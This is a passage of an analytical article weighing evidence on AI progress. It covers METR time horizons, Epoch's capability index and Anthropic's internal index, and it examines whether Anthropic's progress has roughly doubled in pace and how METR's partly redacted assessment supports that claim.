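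This version gives a later and more demanding test. Starting from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, METR's 196-day doubling time gives a horizon of about 6 hours by early July 2026. Once reasoning has passed the midpoint of its S-curve, it can at most double the total, so the model allows horizons of up to roughly 12 hours if the base has nearly stopped improving. Faisal's report of METR's November 2026 update suggests a horizon of around 40 hours. The new tasks differ from the old ones, but they would have to more than triple the measured horizon to reconcile that result with the plateau.

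The ECI shows no slowdown after June 2025 either. The best score rose by 15 points in the following year, from o3-pro to Claude Fable 5, in line with the trend for reasoning models. If time horizons had levelled off near 200 minutes because general capability had stopped improving, the index should have flattened too.

Ge and colleagues presented the plateau as an alternative worth considering, not a firm forecast, and part of their argument holds even though their curves failed. If growth comes from a succession of new methods, each of which eventually stops producing gains, the combined trend can look exponential for years and then level off when no new method arrives. Past scores can't show when that will happen.

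A short lull cannot establish a real change of pace. No model in Epoch AI's September data beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 in the nine weeks after its release. By 13 August 2026 the trend line had reached 164.5, but the 90% interval for the next record-setting model started at 161.2, below Fable 5's score. The index had also gone 15 weeks without a new record between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro before growth resumed.

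## Has Anthropic's rate of progress doubled, and how firmly do its scores show it?

Epoch AI's index shows no clear change of pace at the public frontier since the first reasoning models. Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, shows a speedup among Anthropic's own models. When Anthropic first reported the speedup in April 2026, it depended on a single model. By November, METR had data on more models, including unreleased ones, and estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

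### One model and two breakpoints

The first estimate appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing report released with the model on 7 April. The next day Anthropic revised the naming in the card so that readers wouldn't confuse its index with Epoch AI's public one. Anthropic published the scores only as a chart, so AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* relies on values extracted from the image.

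Anthropic fitted trends that change slope at a breakpoint, and tried several breakpoints. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two of the results:

| Breakpoint | Slope before (points per year) | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 hardly changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. Mythos Preview came out 134 days after Opus 4.5 and only 61 days after Opus 4.6. If a model scores e points above the old trend line t years after the breakpoint, the later slope rises by roughly e/t, so a shorter final segment gives a steeper line.

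Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, supplied a value for e. The line through Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Gaining those 5.8 points over 134 days would make the pace 2.2 times the old one, and gaining them over 61 days would make it 3.6 times. (These ratios differ from Anthropic's partly because the earlier slope is different.)

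The ratio depends almost as much on the announcement date. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, announcing the same model a month earlier would have raised the ratio from 3.6 to 7.0, and a month later would have lowered it to 2.4. Either change would have shifted the model's lead over the trend by only a month, so "about five months ahead" describes the April evidence better than any ratio.

### A second model on the old line

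Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7's score was 1.0 point above the old trend line, which Anthropic considered within normal error. But it scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it wasn't a frontier model and had no direct effect on Anthropic's slope ratio.

The next table shows how much this rule matters, assuming the earlier slope stays at 13.6, the two lines meet at Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 was exactly on the old line.

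| Models used after Opus 4.5 | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 1.1 |

The acceleration almost disappears when Mythos Preview is excluded. Todd made this objection in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, arguing that one data point should barely change the best estimate of a trend. He thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up with competitors, and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger. A developer can reach future capabilities sooner by training a much larger model, but it can't keep increasing model size at that rate.

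Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card, also took Opus 4.7's result as a sign that Mythos Preview's lead came from its size. Mythos Preview scored about 4.5 points higher than Opus 4.7 after adjusting for the nine days between them, equal to four months of progress at the old pace. This gap is a rough estimate of the benefit of the larger model, though the two may have differed in other ways.

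### Anthropic's trend and everyone else's

Another objection was that Anthropic had merely caught up. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and compared them with other companies' scores. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam found Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models but not for the industry. Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's and were now narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the comparison was meaningful. Zvi thought it was, but he also thought Claude models should still be compared with earlier Claude models, because they share relative weaknesses on the index.

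Both findings can be right. If the frontier gains 14 points a year and a company starts the year 5 points behind, it has to gain 19 points that year to catch up. It would then be improving about 1.4 times as fast as the industry, even though the frontier has not sped up. The extra growth ends once the company has caught up, unless it pushes the frontier forward faster than its rivals did.

A reader of Todd's article pointed out that the two charts use the same scores from Anthropic, so the conversion isn't a second measurement. Todd had also heard that Anthropic's scores were too high because it had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Such an error would distort a comparison with OpenAI's models but wouldn't change the ratio of two slopes.

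### The estimates after April

Anthropic released several models over the next three months, but few could extend the frontier. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Opus 4.8 did not surpass Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June, but Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model, so they count as one new data point. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated it no more capable overall than Fable 5.

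The published estimates of the acceleration nevertheless continued to change:

| Published | Where | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview system card | 1.86 or 4.28, depending on the breakpoint |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's risk report | Less than 2 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Autumn 2026 | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
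| November 2026 | METR's assessment | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

The last three figures don't show that the pace rose during the autumn, although they look like a steady increase. The first is only a lower bound, and METR used unreleased models that the Haiku 5.5 estimate left out, as Infobae reported.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one, at the earlier rate. METR published the assessment after 11 weeks of access to the company's data, which included benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 people.

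METR also gave a broader judgement, separate from the statistical result, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is rightly wider than the interval for the slope of the scores, which doesn't cover the possibility that the index is a poor measure of capability. The slope's interval may itself be somewhat too narrow if METR placed the break in October 2025 because the scores seemed to bend there, since searching for a date adds uncertainty.

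Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out. Almost every version still gave a figure of around 2. By then the acceleration depended less on Mythos Preview than it had in April. According to Zvi, the finding went against what METR's team had expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

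The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one. In its public report in August, the company put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Rodriguez writes that METR got 1.97 from the private numbers, and KSL reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. The uncertainty is far too large for scores to show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. In a later filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expected from its next models.

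### Why the unreleased models matter

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models in METR's data. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

These models do more than raise the slope, because they help to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. The following table uses the earlier slope of 13.6 points a year to compare a single jump at Mythos Preview with a pace that rose to 1.9 times in October 2025:

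| Date | Points above the old line after a single jump | Points above the old line at 1.9 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 0 | 4 |
| April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | 6 | 6 |
| October 2026 (Model 4) | 6 | 12 |

Mythos Preview fits both readings equally well. Opus 4.6 fits the jump better because Anthropic's earlier scores lay close to a straight line, but that line was fitted partly to Opus 4.6 itself. The two readings are 6 points apart by October, so models from the summer and autumn are a much better test. Zvi concludes that Anthropic's internal scores rule out the single jump, but Anthropic has not released them in a form that would let outsiders check this.

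The size of the ratio is weaker evidence than this pattern. Even if the pace were the same before and after it, a 5.8-point jump halfway through the year would make the end-to-end slope 1.4 times the old one and a least-squares slope 1.6 times. The published ratio of 1.7 is only slightly higher than one jump could explain, and the lower end of METR's interval is 1.5.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a reading between the two, which Rodriguez considers the strongest objection to METR's result. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-time gain. Ord estimates that after allowing for this gain, the scores show progress at about 1.4 times the old rate. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The old rate was 13.6 points a year, and 1.9 times that is about 26. Subtracting the 5.8-point jump leaves about 20, or nearly 1.5 times the old rate.

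Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the result more seriously. This reasonably defends METR's judgement, but it doesn't contradict Ord's reading of the scores. For anyone without access to the redacted evidence, 1.4 is still a plausible estimate of the lasting change.

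Mixing completion dates with release dates could also inflate the ratio. If METR plotted Model 4 at the date it finished training but older models at their public release dates, and Model 4 would normally have come out two months later, a true ratio of 1.6 would appear as 1.9.

### How unusual was the earlier pace?

METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, gives several reasons why the acceleration may be overstated. One is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. Slow earlier progress would raise the ratio of recent to earlier progress even if recent progress were not unusually fast.

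Even the earlier slope is uncertain. Anthropic estimated it at 15.5 points a year in one fit for the Mythos Preview card and 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card. A recent pace of 26 points a year would be 1.7 times the first figure and 1.9 times the second. The two cards may have used slightly different versions of the index, but the difference between their estimates changes the ratio as much as adding the unreleased models did.

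Rodriguez says Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its competitors had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he checked it against public data, but the check convinced him. It also makes an error in Anthropic's private scores a less likely explanation. If Anthropic was catching up, though, the result would imply less about the industry as a whole.

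### The redacted evidence

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose which of them relied on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

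Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other developers speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a separate analysis from Anthropic.

Anthropic has a stronger case for keeping its training methods secret than its benchmark scores. If it published a table of AECI values and completion dates, without describing how it achieved them, others could test the choice of breakpoint and whether the scores reflect a single jump. The table would still show competitors how far ahead the unreleased models are.

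Even access to the full evidence would leave some doubt. METR says that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

### Test scores and everyday work

METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and the AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that such measures are badly misleading about real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes tasks of different lengths inside their companies. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizon converted from index scores was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41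 times as long as Google's.

Familiarity with a project explains some of this gap, since a specialist can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer on whom METR bases its task lengths. The gap is also weak evidence about acceleration, because a constant factor of 33 would not change the growth rate.

Naam's stronger point is the slower growth of OpenAI's internal horizon. But that evidence comes from a different company, and without comparable data from before October 2025, it can't show whether Anthropic's pace has changed. It is still a reason not to assume that a doubling on the AECI means a doubling in useful work.

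METR notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores haven't started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### What could have caused it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of it. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace is due to AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. METR is very uncertain about the 80%, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

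Anthropic gave a different explanation for Mythos Preview in its April system card. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Staff estimated in an informal poll that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because research also needs compute for experiments. Todd thought the real productivity gain was nearer 1.6 times, enough to speed up progress by about 1.2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the evidence on the model's effect on research "extremely limited".

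These accounts are compatible if AI's contribution grew during 2026, as METR believes. By October, staff were reporting that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR got more specific examples from interviews, such as researchers finding promising directions by having Claude try many ideas at once.

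According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. METR's finding excludes faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also spends on staff, data and experiments. Separating these inputs from the effect of AI would require the internal figures that Anthropic redacted.
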